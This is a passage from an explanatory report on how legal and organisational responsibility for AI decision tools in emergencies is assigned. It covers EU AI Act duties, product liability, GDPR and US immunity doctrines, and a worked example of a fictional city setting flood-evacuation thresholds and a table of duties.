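The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) should eventually make such cases easier to judge, but their wording is cautious. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes a passage under which emergency patient triage systems "may qualify". The guidelines were still a draft when the EU amended the Act in July 2026, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

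### What developers owe

The Act calls the main parties "providers" and "deployers". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes both definitions. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. This is usually the developer. A *deployer*, such as a dispatch centre, uses the system under its own authority. A public body that builds its own tool is both. The Act gives the decision-maker no separate role, so a mayor's personal duties come mainly from national law.

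Providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, in the version on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the logs must record events that help people spot risks, monitor the system and notice substantial changes to it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, so the provider of a dispatch system has to work out which events to log.

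*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs leave out much of what goes wrong when people work with AI. These logs typically record inputs, outputs, times and software versions, but many serious failures come from confusion over who was doing what. For example, a dispatch centre's log might show that the software ranked a call fourth at 02:13, but not that the dispatcher thought a colleague was checking the ranking.

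Article 13 requires instructions that deployers can understand. The instructions must give the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger people. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system works for particular groups and what input data it needs. A triage tool that performs worse on children should therefore come with a warning about this. The provider must separately keep technical documentation for regulators.

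Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticise this approach for placing the duty mainly on providers. They argue that it doesn't deal adequately with design and working context as causes of the bias, and that awareness is hard to enforce. A provider that warns dispatchers about over-trust still can't reduce the number of calls they have to handle in an hour.

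The final text of Article 14 doesn't rule out full automation, although SAPEA reads it that way. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which it requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and two people must normally verify the match separately. For other high-risk systems, people must be able to intervene, in proportion to the risks and the system's autonomy. A system that sends ambulances by itself could therefore comply if a trained person can watch it and stop it in time. Some of SAPEA's article numbers come from drafts of the Act. For example, the duties of deployers were in Article 29 of the Commission's 2021 proposal and are now in Article 26.

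### What the agency owes

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This gives operators some legal protection against becoming moral crumple zones. A centre that puts an untrained temporary worker in charge of a dispatch system, without the power to overrule it, breaches its own duty regardless of what the worker does.

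The deployer must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If a dispatch centre feeds its software an outdated map of road closures, it can't blame the provider for all the consequences.

When a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must tell the provider and the regulator without undue delay and suspend use. Suspending use could be dangerous in a crisis. If a centre switches off its dispatch software during a flood without enough staff and a paper procedure to take over, callers may wait even longer. After a *serious incident*, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, and then the regulator. The definition includes any incident or malfunction that leads to a death, even indirectly.

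Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A public inquiry can easily take longer than that to begin, so an agency that deletes its logs after six months may destroy the evidence it needs to defend itself. Deployers must also tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Public authorities may not use such a system if it is missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems.

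Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the likely effects of most listed systems on fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must cover who may suffer harm, how people will oversee the system, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. Public bodies must send the results to the regulator. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that member states may demand a stricter assessment but can't add to the duties of providers, which are the same across the EU. On that reading, a government that wants more scrutiny of dispatch software has more freedom to impose it on its own agencies than on the companies that sell to them.

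Regulators can fine those who break these rules, but each member state decides how far regulators may fine public authorities. The fines don't go to victims. An affected person can complain to the regulator and, under Article 86, can often demand an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them.

### When an agency or integrator becomes the provider

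The Act has no separate role for an integrator. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, observes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's roles. Article 25 deals with this by moving the provider's duties to any other organisation that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

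The last of these could surprise a civil protection authority. Suppose it buys the flood map, which is not high-risk, and its own engineers adapt the map to decide where rescue boats go first. By changing the purpose, the authority becomes the provider of a high-risk dispatch system. It then has to produce the instructions, logs and technical documentation for a model it did not build.

The original developer must normally give the new provider sufficient documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. The 2026 amendments spelled out these items. But the developer owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the sales documents could therefore leave the authority with all the duties of a provider and no right to the information it needs to meet them. The authority should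 look for such a sentence before its engineers start work.

Companies that supply a component or model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, access and help they will give. Most free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not.

### Military use, urgent use and the delayed dates

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company supplies or uses them. The law of armed conflict still governs how armed forces use these systems. Targeting software is exempt from the Act, but an army that lends its drone-mapping system to civilian rescuers during a flood loses the exemption for that use, because the system is no longer used exclusively for such purposes. Whether the system is then high-risk depends on what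 the rescuers use it for.

The Act also makes an exception for civilian emergencies. Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must normally complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 46, a regulator can authorise temporary use before the assessment is complete for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life. When there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, civil protection authorities may start using a system first and request authorisation without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, the authorities must stop using the system and discard its results, but this cannot undo actions already taken, such as an evacuation.

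Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency dispatch, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

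If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the December 2027 deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Many older systems will therefore be exempt for a time, and dispatch centres could keep buying a 2027 product. But the Act as adopted in 2024 set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

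A weaker duty already covers both the flood map and dispatch software. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to help staff develop that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. For an agency whose tools are not high-risk, this may be the only part of the Act that affects how it trains its staff.

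### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act gives the families in the flooded district no right to compensation. They would seek it under national law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which sets no-fault liability rules for defective products. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. Only individuals can claim, so the town could not use it to recover the cost of its flooded school.

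The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft act in September 2025. People generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so if a member state misses the deadline, victims may have to wait for its new law or argue their case under the old one. A flood model that the developer supplied in 2024 remains under the old rules regardless.

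If the river town's system is new enough to be covered, the families have to prove that the software was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The families know their street was unmarked on the map, but they don't have the code or the test results.

Under the directive, if the families present enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the families need only show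 that a defect, or its link to the deaths, is likely. The company can then try to prove the opposite.

The postponement of the AI Act weakens one of these presumptions. The Act's high-risk requirements don't bind anyone until December 2027, so a victim of faulty dispatch software can't point to a breach of them before then. Victims of a faulty flood map may never be able to, since the map is probably not high-risk.

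The families could sue the developer and, if the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative. They could also sue a company that supplied a defective component, or one that substantially modified the product outside the developer's control. In the stale gauge case, the integrator could be liable on one of these grounds because of its code for filling gaps. Liability is joint and several, but the companies have defences. In most countries, for example, a developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control.

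The directive may not cover every forecast. According to its introductory notes, information is not a product. Software that calculates flood risk clearly falls within the rules, but a weather service that only publishes a forecast might argue that it supplied information. Courts will have to decide whether a live map counts as a product or as information.

The directive also does not cover an agency that only used the software, or a mayor who followed its advice. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue such users when they were at fault. Courts could have ordered them to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that their fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, which leaves claims against agencies to each member state's rules on fault and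 state liability. A family may therefore find it easier to obtain evidence from a software company than from its own civil protection authority, which is awkward if the authority should answer first.

### When a score is already a decision

Data protection law restricts automation more directly than Article 14 does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their personal data if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example, where a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce only a score and a person make the decision.

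In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice largely stopped companies that produce scores from avoiding responsibility by arguing that someone else makes the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. The judges reasoned that otherwise she could not get an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score was produced, and SCHUFA would not have to give her one.

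The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning also applies fairly well to a hospital or dispatch centre. If a company's software gives each emergency patient a score and nurses almost never depart from it, the score could count as the decision, and the company could have duties to patients it never meets. Over-trust in the score would then have legal consequences, because how nurses use it would help determine its legal status. A regulator could check how much nurses rely on the score by counting how often they overrule it.

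The comparison has limits. The SCHUFA judgment relied on evidence that a low score led to refusal in almost every case, and the Court didn't say how much weaker the reliance could be and still count as "strong". A nurse who examines the patient before looking at the score is in a different position from a lender who almost always refuses applicants with low scores. Article 22 also protects only individuals whose data the software processes. It would rarely help a district that a flood model ranked too low, because the model assessed a stretch of river and not the people living beside it.

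### Immunity in the United States

An American family suing over a federal flood warning would first have to overcome the government's immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many claims for negligence by federal employees, but it excludes claims based on *discretionary functions*, which are choices that involve judgement about public policy. This exception applies even if the official abused that discretion. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the exception depends on whether the official had a real choice and whether it was the kind of policy choice that Congress meant to protect.

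The broken weather buoy in *Brown v. United States* (1986) resembles the stale gauge. In 1980, fishermen drowned in a storm off New England that the National Weather Service had failed to predict. A buoy in the area had a faulty wind sensor. A trial judge awarded the fishermen's families damages, but an appeals court reversed the award, treating the government's decisions about how to collect forecast data as discretionary. A court could take the same view of an agency that chooses a flood model, sets its alert threshold or decides how many gauges to repair.

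The exception does not apply when a binding rule leaves the official no choice. If a federal procedure requires the duty officer to confirm that every gauge has reported within the hour, an officer who skips the check is not making a policy judgement. This gives agencies a poor incentive, because precise safety rules give victims more grounds to sue than vague ones do. The federal statute does not cover a town's mayor, whose immunity depends on state law.

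The supplier may have protection too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot sued the manufacturer after his son drowned in a crash. He claimed that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

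- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The judges reasoned that a contractor facing such claims would raise its prices or refuse to build what the government had chosen. The government would then pay indirectly for a choice that the law protects.

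A developer of military AI could try to use this defence, but machine learning fits the first condition badly. An officer may have approved a required level of accuracy without approving, or even knowing, how the model treats missing data. The defence is also weaker for standard products. The Court gave the example of a government that orders stock helicopters by model number, without showing any particular interest in which way the hatch opens. The duty to warn gives suppliers more reason to disclose known weaknesses than to look for unknown ones.

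When both protections apply, the victim may get nothing from the agency, because it made a policy choice, or from the contractor, because it built what the agency chose. European product liability law offers developers a narrower excuse. It covers defects that result from complying with a legal requirement, and a customer's specification would not normally count as one.

### What a contract can and cannot shift

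The developer and the civil protection authority can agree by contract on who maintains the gauges, who pays for testing and who reimburses whom after a claim. Because the families and the regulator are not parties to that contract, it usually cannot remove the legal duties owed to them.

| Duty | Who owes it by law | What a contract can change |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, instructions and oversight features for a high-risk system | The provider | Who does the work and pays for it; the provider still answers to the regulator |
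| A provider's duties after another organisation rebrands the system | The organisation whose name is on it | The parties can allocate these duties differently |
| A provider's duties after a substantial modification or a new high-risk purpose | Whoever made the change | Article 25 has no similar allowance here, though the new provider can buy help |
| Information and access from a component supplier | The supplier and the provider | The parties must settle the details in writing |
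| Trained overseers, monitoring, incident reports and the rights assessment | The deployer | It can hire help but remains answerable |
| Compensation for a defective product in the EU | The manufacturer and other liable companies | Nothing that reduces a victim's claim; the companies can share the cost among themselves |
| Liability for a design defect in US military equipment | The supplier, under state law | Precise government specifications may give the supplier a defence against victims |

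The last row is unusual because a contract between a government and its supplier can affect people who never agreed to it. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive forbids contract terms that limit a victim's claim. It does allow a manufacturer to agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose component it uses, but the victim can still claim the full amount from either of them.

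A developer's promise to cover all claims against an authority is useful only if the developer can pay. If the developer goes bankrupt, the authority still owes whatever national law requires. A small town therefore has reason to ask for proof of insurance along with the promise.

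## Assigning duties before the crisis

The law assigns duties to organisations, and contracts divide the costs between them, but neither determines which person in a control room or software company has to answer for a particular number on the screen. An agency has to work that out before a crisis. It can do so in six steps: list the choices that shape a recommendation, record who has power over each, name one accountable person per choice, look for choices with no owner or more than one, plan the handovers, and rehearse.

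In the fictional city of Eddisford, 5,000 of the 60,000 residents live on low ground behind an embankment. The city has bought a flood tool that displays either "evacuate" or "stay", and the mayor gives the order.

### List the choices

It helps to start with the decision and work backwards. When Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines in 2013, aid organisations could collect and analyse far more data than before. But Lee, Comes and colleagues (2022), in *Roadmap Towards Responsible AI in Crisis Resilience Management*, describe confusion about which decisions the data was meant to support. Responders were overloaded and neglected important information.

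Eddisford's staff start from the evacuation order and find six choices behind it:

- **Data:** which gauges and rain forecasts the tool uses, and what it does when one of them goes silent.
- **Objective:** what the tool tries to predict. Eddisford's tool predicts when the river will top the embankment, but the only road out runs through an underpass that floods two hours earlier.
- **Alert threshold:** the probability at which "stay" changes to "evacuate".
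- **Display:** whether the duty officer sees a probability or only a word.
- **Permitted use:** the stretches of river and the kinds of decision for which the city allows the tool.
- **Power to act:** who can order, delay or cancel an evacuation, and who can switch the tool off.

A tool's objective is easy to overlook because it seems obvious that a flood tool predicts floods. Lee and colleagues observed that developers design crisis models to be efficient for crisis managers and their organisations, partly because nobody had turned principles such as impartiality into terms a model can use. An agency that never discusses the objective will probably get a tool designed for efficiency, even if other goals matter more to it.

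### The decision hidden in a default setting

The rule that evacuation is worthwhile when the probability of a flood exceeds *C*/*L* comes from comparing average costs. Evacuating costs *C* whether or not the flood comes. Staying costs nothing if the embankment holds and *L* if it fails, where *L* counts only the harm that evacuating would have prevented. Damage to buildings is excluded, for example, because it happens either way. If the forecast probability of a flood is *p*, staying costs *p* × *L* on average. Evacuating therefore costs less on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

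In Eddisford, an evacuation costs €4 million in buses, shelters, overtime and lost trade, and the city assumes an evacuation would avert a loss of €40 million if a flood came. Evacuating is therefore financially worthwhile when the probability of a flood exceeds 4/40, or 10%.

The supplier delivered the tool with a threshold of 30%, and nobody changed it. One night the forecast reaches 20% and the screen shows "stay". The expected loss from staying is 20% of €40 million, or €8 million, which is twice the €4 million cost of evacuating. Over ten such nights, the city could expect about two floods. Staying every time would cost around €80 million, compared with €40 million for evacuating every time, with about eight false alarms.

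Between 10% and 30%, the tool advises against evacuations that the city's own figures support. The mayor can't tell, because one word on the screen combines a scientific estimate with someone else's judgement about costs. The forecast itself may be good, and the supplier may have had a sensible reason for choosing 30%, such as earlier customers for whom evacuation was more expensive.

That judgement includes the value of lives. Suppose the €40 million consists of €10 million in rescue costs, medical care and lost vehicles, plus ten deaths that the city values at €3 million each. A 30% threshold makes sense only if the averted loss is about €13.3 million, which leaves €3.3 million for the ten deaths, or roughly €330,000 each. If the city valued each life at €6 million, the threshold would fall to just under 6%. Any threshold, including a default that nobody discussed, implies a price on a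 life, although many people dislike setting one.

The rule also has limits. It minimises the average cost over many nights, but a city that couldn't recover from one terrible flood may reasonably evacuate at a lower probability. It also leaves out the value of waiting. At 12%, with ten hours left and an evacuation that takes six, the mayor can wait for the next forecast. Finally, the averted loss depends on people leaving. If half the residents ignore the order because of past false alarms, an evacuation averts only about €20 million, and the threshold rises to 20%.

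### Record who controls, who knows and who could stop

For each choice, Eddisford's staff ask who controls it, who knows its risks and who could stop it. The three questions often have different answers. For example, the supplier picked the threshold. Its engineers know how often the tool misses floods at each setting, and the city's finance office knows how much an evacuation costs. A contractor with the administrator password could change the threshold in a minute.

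*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar test, which assigns responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. A table with a single "owner" column would hide these differences. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem in hiring software. When one vendor supplies the part that reads CVs and another supplies the part that ranks applicants, one organisation can be legally responsible while another has technical control.

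Planners should ask who can change a rule as well as who decides under it. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a preprint from a security company, treats these as separate powers. In Eddisford the mayor decides under the threshold, but the contractor can change it, perhaps by accident during a routine update.

Duties become harder to assign as more companies become involved. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes systems in which several organisations exchange data to produce a result together, while each controls its own part. Even a home thermostat may depend on data from a national weather service, which relies on thermometers that other people own. Software companies used to hand over a finished product, but many now run part of it on their own servers, under contracts that often let them change or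 withdraw the service at will.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which an organisation can't see its own supply chain. It usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those companies deal with, but little further. Eddisford knows its supplier, and the contract mentions a cloud company, but it doesn't know that the supplier buys rainfall estimates from a firm that cleans up radar images. The radar firm doesn't know that 5,000 people depend on its images, so it might schedule maintenance for a stormy night.

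This makes it difficult for anyone to assess the risks. An assessor needs to know both how the tool works and where people use it, and often no single organisation knows both. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* lists several reasons why companies don't pass warnings down the chain. They keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when two components are combined. For example, the radar firm might record missing data as zero, and the supplier's model might read zero as no rain. Each convention is reasonable on its own, but together they would cause the model to read a radar failure as dry weather. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), each boundary between organisations also gives them another opportunity to deflect blame.

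Language models can add choices that are even harder to see. *Position is Power* (2025) studies system prompts, the instructions that a company gives a language model before a user types anything. Every organisation in the chain can add its own, and those further along often don't know about the earlier ones. If Eddisford's supplier added a model that summarises the forecast for the mayor, one company might have instructed it to be brief and another to avoid alarming people. If the summaries then played down floods, the city couldn't tell whether one instruction or the combination was to blame.

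The chain can also change from one night to the next. If the main rainfall feed fails, the software may switch to a backup from a company that wasn't on the city's list. A complete map of the chain is therefore probably impossible.

To limit the work, Cobbe and colleagues suggest concentrating on the organisations that affect the outcome and worrying less about those that could be replaced without changing it. Eddisford can ask each direct supplier which companies' failure would alter a recommendation, and require notice before any of those companies changes. The integrator is a good place to start because it has to test the connected system anyway.

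Public sources can fill some of the gaps. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map links between about 9,700 organisations. Its search started from 36 large model developers and can't find private deals, so it might show which cloud company a well-known supplier uses but would probably miss the radar firm.

Cobbe and colleagues make a conceptual argument. They didn't measure how far along the supply chain organisations can see, and they offer no detailed remedy. They criticised the draft EU AI Act for giving downstream users duties they could never meet and the original developer none. Article 25 of the final Act partly addresses this criticism, but only for high-risk systems, so Eddisford will probably have to get the information through its contract.

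### Name one person for each choice

Eddisford names one accountable person for each choice. Their job is to know how things stand, to change the choice or stop the tool when it becomes unsafe, and to explain the choice afterwards. They don't have to do all the work or take all the blame if people drown. If they lack the power to do their job, the city has only decided in advance whom to blame. Lee and colleagues warn that the burden of accountability can deter agencies from adopting a system, which is a good reason to keep each duty narrow.

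Choosing the threshold is the hardest duty to assign. The supplier knows the tool's error rates but not the city's costs, and it has no mandate to weigh those costs against residents' lives. A hydrologist can help estimate how many people would drown, but can't use hydrology to decide how much to spend on saving them.

The mayor has a better claim to set the risk threshold, because voters chose her and she will have to live with the result. Lee and colleagues recommend that a model give the likelihood of flooding instead of a yes or no, so that officials can weigh it against their own threshold. In Eddisford, a mayor who saw "20%" could have compared it with the 10% threshold and spotted the problem at once. But if each official applies a private threshold, the same forecast could lead to an evacuation one day and not another, depending on who is on duty.

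*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that senior officials approve the thresholds for referring a matter to a higher level, and it rules out passing public responsibility to vendors. Setting the threshold is also a political choice, so the city council should vote on it after reviewing the hydrologist's and the finance office's figures.

The problem with a council vote is that the majority could choose a threshold that mainly suits itself. In Eddisford, 55,000 residents on high ground help pay for every evacuation, but only the 5,000 on low ground are at risk of flooding. The council should therefore hear from the low-ground residents first and publish the value it has placed on a life, so that they can object to it. It should also set a date to review the figure. Lee and colleagues point out that people's values can change drastically in a crisis,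 and a figure the council adopted after ten dry years may look wrong after a flood.

Eddisford's council adopts 10%. The tool now shows the probability next to the word, and the mayor may depart from the threshold if she gives a reason. This is the table for the fictional city:

| Choice | Who controls it | Who knows its risks | Who could stop it | Accountable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Water agency (gauges); integrator (code that fills gaps) | Gauge technicians; integrator's engineers | Duty officer, by collecting readings by phone | City flood engineer |
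| Objective | Supplier | Supplier's modellers; city traffic office, which knows about the underpass | Head of civil protection, by refusing to use the tool for this purpose | City flood engineer |
| Alert threshold | Council; in practice also anyone with the administrator password | Supplier (missed floods); finance office (costs); low-ground residents | Chair of the council's safety committee or head of civil protection, by switching the tool off | Chair of the council's safety committee |
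| Display | Supplier's designers | Duty officers | Control-room manager, by having officers read out the probability | Control-room manager |
| Permitted use | Head of civil protection | University hydrologist; supplier | Head of civil protection | Head of civil protection |
| Power to act | Mayor | Police, hospital and bus managers | Mayor, or her deputy if nobody can reach her | Mayor |

The city can guard against unnoticed changes to the threshold by adapting a rule from *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which sets out roles for organisations that run AI agents. Under that rule, a new policy needs two signatures before it takes effect, but an auditor can impose an immediate restriction. In Eddisford, the committee chair and the head of civil protection must both sign any change that the council approves, but either of them can switch the tool off alone.

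### What RACI charts leave out

Many organisations record duties in a *RACI chart*, a grid of tasks and roles where the letter in each cell stands for responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. "Responsible" here means only doing the work, a much narrower sense than moral or legal responsibility. The "accountable" person approves the work and answers for it. For Eddisford's threshold, the hydrologist and the finance office would be responsible, the committee chair accountable, the hospital and low-ground residents consulted, and the duty officers informed.

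Such a chart fits on one page and shows when two managers both think they have the final word. But because it usually lists tasks, it can omit responsibility for leaving a default setting unchanged. *HADA* (2025) avoids this in an example chart for an AI tool that decides on loans. The chart has a row for setting the optimisation target, the quantity that the tool tries to maximise or minimise, with one role accountable and another responsible. A critic of the tool could start by asking why no role is listed as consulted.

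A letter also can't show how long to wait for a reply. In the AAM/5C chart's row for triggering an emergency stop, three roles can act and the business owner is "consulted". If a flood tool starts sending people towards the water, nobody should delay stopping it to look for the business owner. Eddisford's version lets the duty officer stop the tool first and consult afterwards.

More basically, the chart doesn't show who is entitled to an answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out this weakness in its own chart, where the "external layer" is accountable for nothing and consulted on nothing, although every record ultimately goes to it. Accountability in Bovens's sense needs a forum that can ask questions, so Eddisford adds a column naming that forum. The committee chair, for example, answers to the full council at a public meeting where low-ground residents can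 speak.

An agency can't simply copy another agency's chart of duties. *HADA* describes its assignments as specific to each organisation, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) leaves the cells of its matrix empty because the right entries depend on the system.

### Starting from roles or from choices

Longo's role table for drone swarms starts from people instead of choices, with rows for interface engineers, the human operator, the mission commander and the organisation. Each row gives a main responsibility and ways to check it, such as design reviews for the engineers, mission logs for the operator and debriefs for the commander. Eddisford could usefully copy those checks, because naming someone as responsible achieves little if nobody reviews what they did.

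But a table that starts from roles can only cover the roles its author thought of. Longo's table has no row for data suppliers, model developers, integrators or researchers. It assigns the mission commander to define "acceptable risk thresholds", which would be fine if the commander chose them. If the threshold came with the software, as in Eddisford, the table would list the wrong person, and the mistake would be hard to spot because the cell would not be blank.

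The commander in Longo's table also authorises the deployment, so the same person sets the limit and makes decisions under it. That may suit a military unit whose superiors have already fixed the limits, but in a city it would let a mayor raise the threshold during a crisis to avoid an unpopular evacuation.

Longo presents the table as a simplified example. His questions for emergency organisations include who sets the thresholds for a swarm's levels of autonomy. The two kinds of table can be used together, with a list of choices to show what needs an owner and a list of roles to show whether one duty officer has been given too many of them.

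### Look for missing and duplicate owners

It is better to check a finished table of duties by asking each person separately which choices they answer for, and comparing the replies, than by looking for empty cells. Someone can fill in the whole table without consulting the people named in it. In Eddisford, the water agency and the integrator each think the other watches for gauges that have stopped reporting, and the flood engineer has only just heard that the job is hers.

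"Not decided yet" is a good reply at this stage. Longo says it is often the most useful one, because it identifies a choice that people can still make well. If an agency punishes managers for admitting gaps, they will leave the gaps out of the table, and the agency will discover them during the flood.

If there is a manual procedure to fall back on, several people can safely share the power to stop a tool, because a needless stop usually does less damage than a missed one. Sharing the power to order an evacuation is riskier, because the police might send residents north while the fire service sends buses south.

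An agency will notice some unassigned duties only when it thinks through a real disaster. In July 2021, European weather services correctly predicted the extent of the floods in north-western Europe. Lee and colleagues report that regional and local officials in Germany dismissed the warnings because they could not imagine so much rain in so short a time. Evacuation orders came late and dozens of people died. Those officials had the power to act, so a table like Eddisford's would have looked complete even if nobody had a duty to challenge a decision-maker who rejects an extreme warning. Eddisford gives that duty to the hydrologist, who must phone the mayor whenever the city plans to disregard a forecast above the threshold.

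### Plan the handovers

A flood can last longer than a single shift. At midnight Eddisford's duty officer notices that a gauge has stopped reporting and starts phoning a farmer who can see the river. When she goes home at two, her replacement sees a normal map and has no reason to phone anyone.

Each accountable person needs a named deputy and a short handover, both spoken and written. The handover should cover current settings, known faults, temporary workarounds and open decisions. The outgoing person stays accountable until the incoming one has repeated the main points and accepted the role, so there is no period when each believes the other is in charge. The decision log should record the time of the change.

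A handover is also a chance to correct mistakes. Lee and colleagues cite research in which decision-makers did not adjust their first decisions even after learning that the original data was flawed. Someone who didn't make the decision may find it easier to drop. The incoming officer should ask what the current plan assumes and what new information would change it.

Handovers between agencies need more preparation. If the army takes over transport, the officer in charge should know whether he may reroute the buses and whether he may cancel the evacuation. In Eddisford, he is responsible for the routes, while the mayor remains responsible for the evacuation order. The city writes this down beforehand because the two may not have met before the handover. Suppliers need deputies as well. If only one engineer understands the gap-filling code, the city should find out before she is unavailable.

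### Rehearse

Lee and colleagues warn that commercial secrecy can prevent other experts from checking a model, so its first real test may come in a crisis, when partner agencies have no reason to trust it. A rehearsal shows whether the people listed in the table can carry out their duties, but it can't replace technical testing.

Eddisford runs one exercise before each flood season. The organisers set the forecast at 20%, put the old word "stay" on the screen and silence one gauge. They make the mayor unreachable for half an hour and swap the duty officers partway through. They time how long it takes for someone to question the word on the screen and for the flood engineer to hear about the gauge, and they check whether the deputy mayor knows that she can give the order. Somebody also calls the supplier's emergency number at three in the morning to check that the round-the-clock help promised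 in the contract is available.

The exercise should include switching the tool off and working from paper for an hour. An officer who has never done this may hesitate to stop a faulty tool, because she doesn't know what would happen next.

People forget a table they last saw in spring. The physicians in Liu and Wu's experiment did best when a reminder of their responsibility appeared as they disagreed with the AI. Eddisford therefore prints the relevant duty on each page of the alert procedure. The page for a forecast between 5% and 15% lists the duty officer's tasks: read the probability aloud to the mayor, check that every gauge has reported within the hour, and phone the hydrologist.

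## What developers must test and disclose

Eddisford's rehearsal can show whether the duty officer knows whom to phone, but not whether a 20% forecast is reliable. The developer has to provide evidence of reliability before the tool goes live, while the city can still refuse the product or restrict its use.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't cover flood maps, so the city should ask for this evidence in its contract. The table lists what a developer should deliver, with invented entries for Eddisford's flood tool.

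| What to deliver | Example for Eddisford |
|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | For advice on evacuating the low ground; not for deciding which streets get boats first |
| Scope conditions | River levels up to 6.2 metres, the highest in the test data; at least three of the four upstream gauges reporting |
| Error rates by place and group | Missed floods and false alarms for each stretch of river, with separate figures for the caravan park |
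| Results from outside the training setting | Forecasts for two rivers that the developer did not use to build the model |
| Silent local trial | One flood season in which the tool records its forecasts and nobody acts on them |
| Conditions for switching off | Two gauges silent, or a forecast more than a metre away from the measured level |
| Notice of updates | Thirty days' warning, with the old and new versions' results on the same past floods |
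| Support in an emergency | An engineer on the phone within 15 minutes, even when other customers are flooding too |

An average can hide differences between places and groups. Suppose a damage assessment tool labels 95% of 900 brick houses correctly, but only 45% of 100 mobile homes. It gets 900 of the 1,000 homes right, so its developer can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. A relief agency that sees only this figure has no reason to send inspectors to the mobile homes.

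### Why a good score may not carry over

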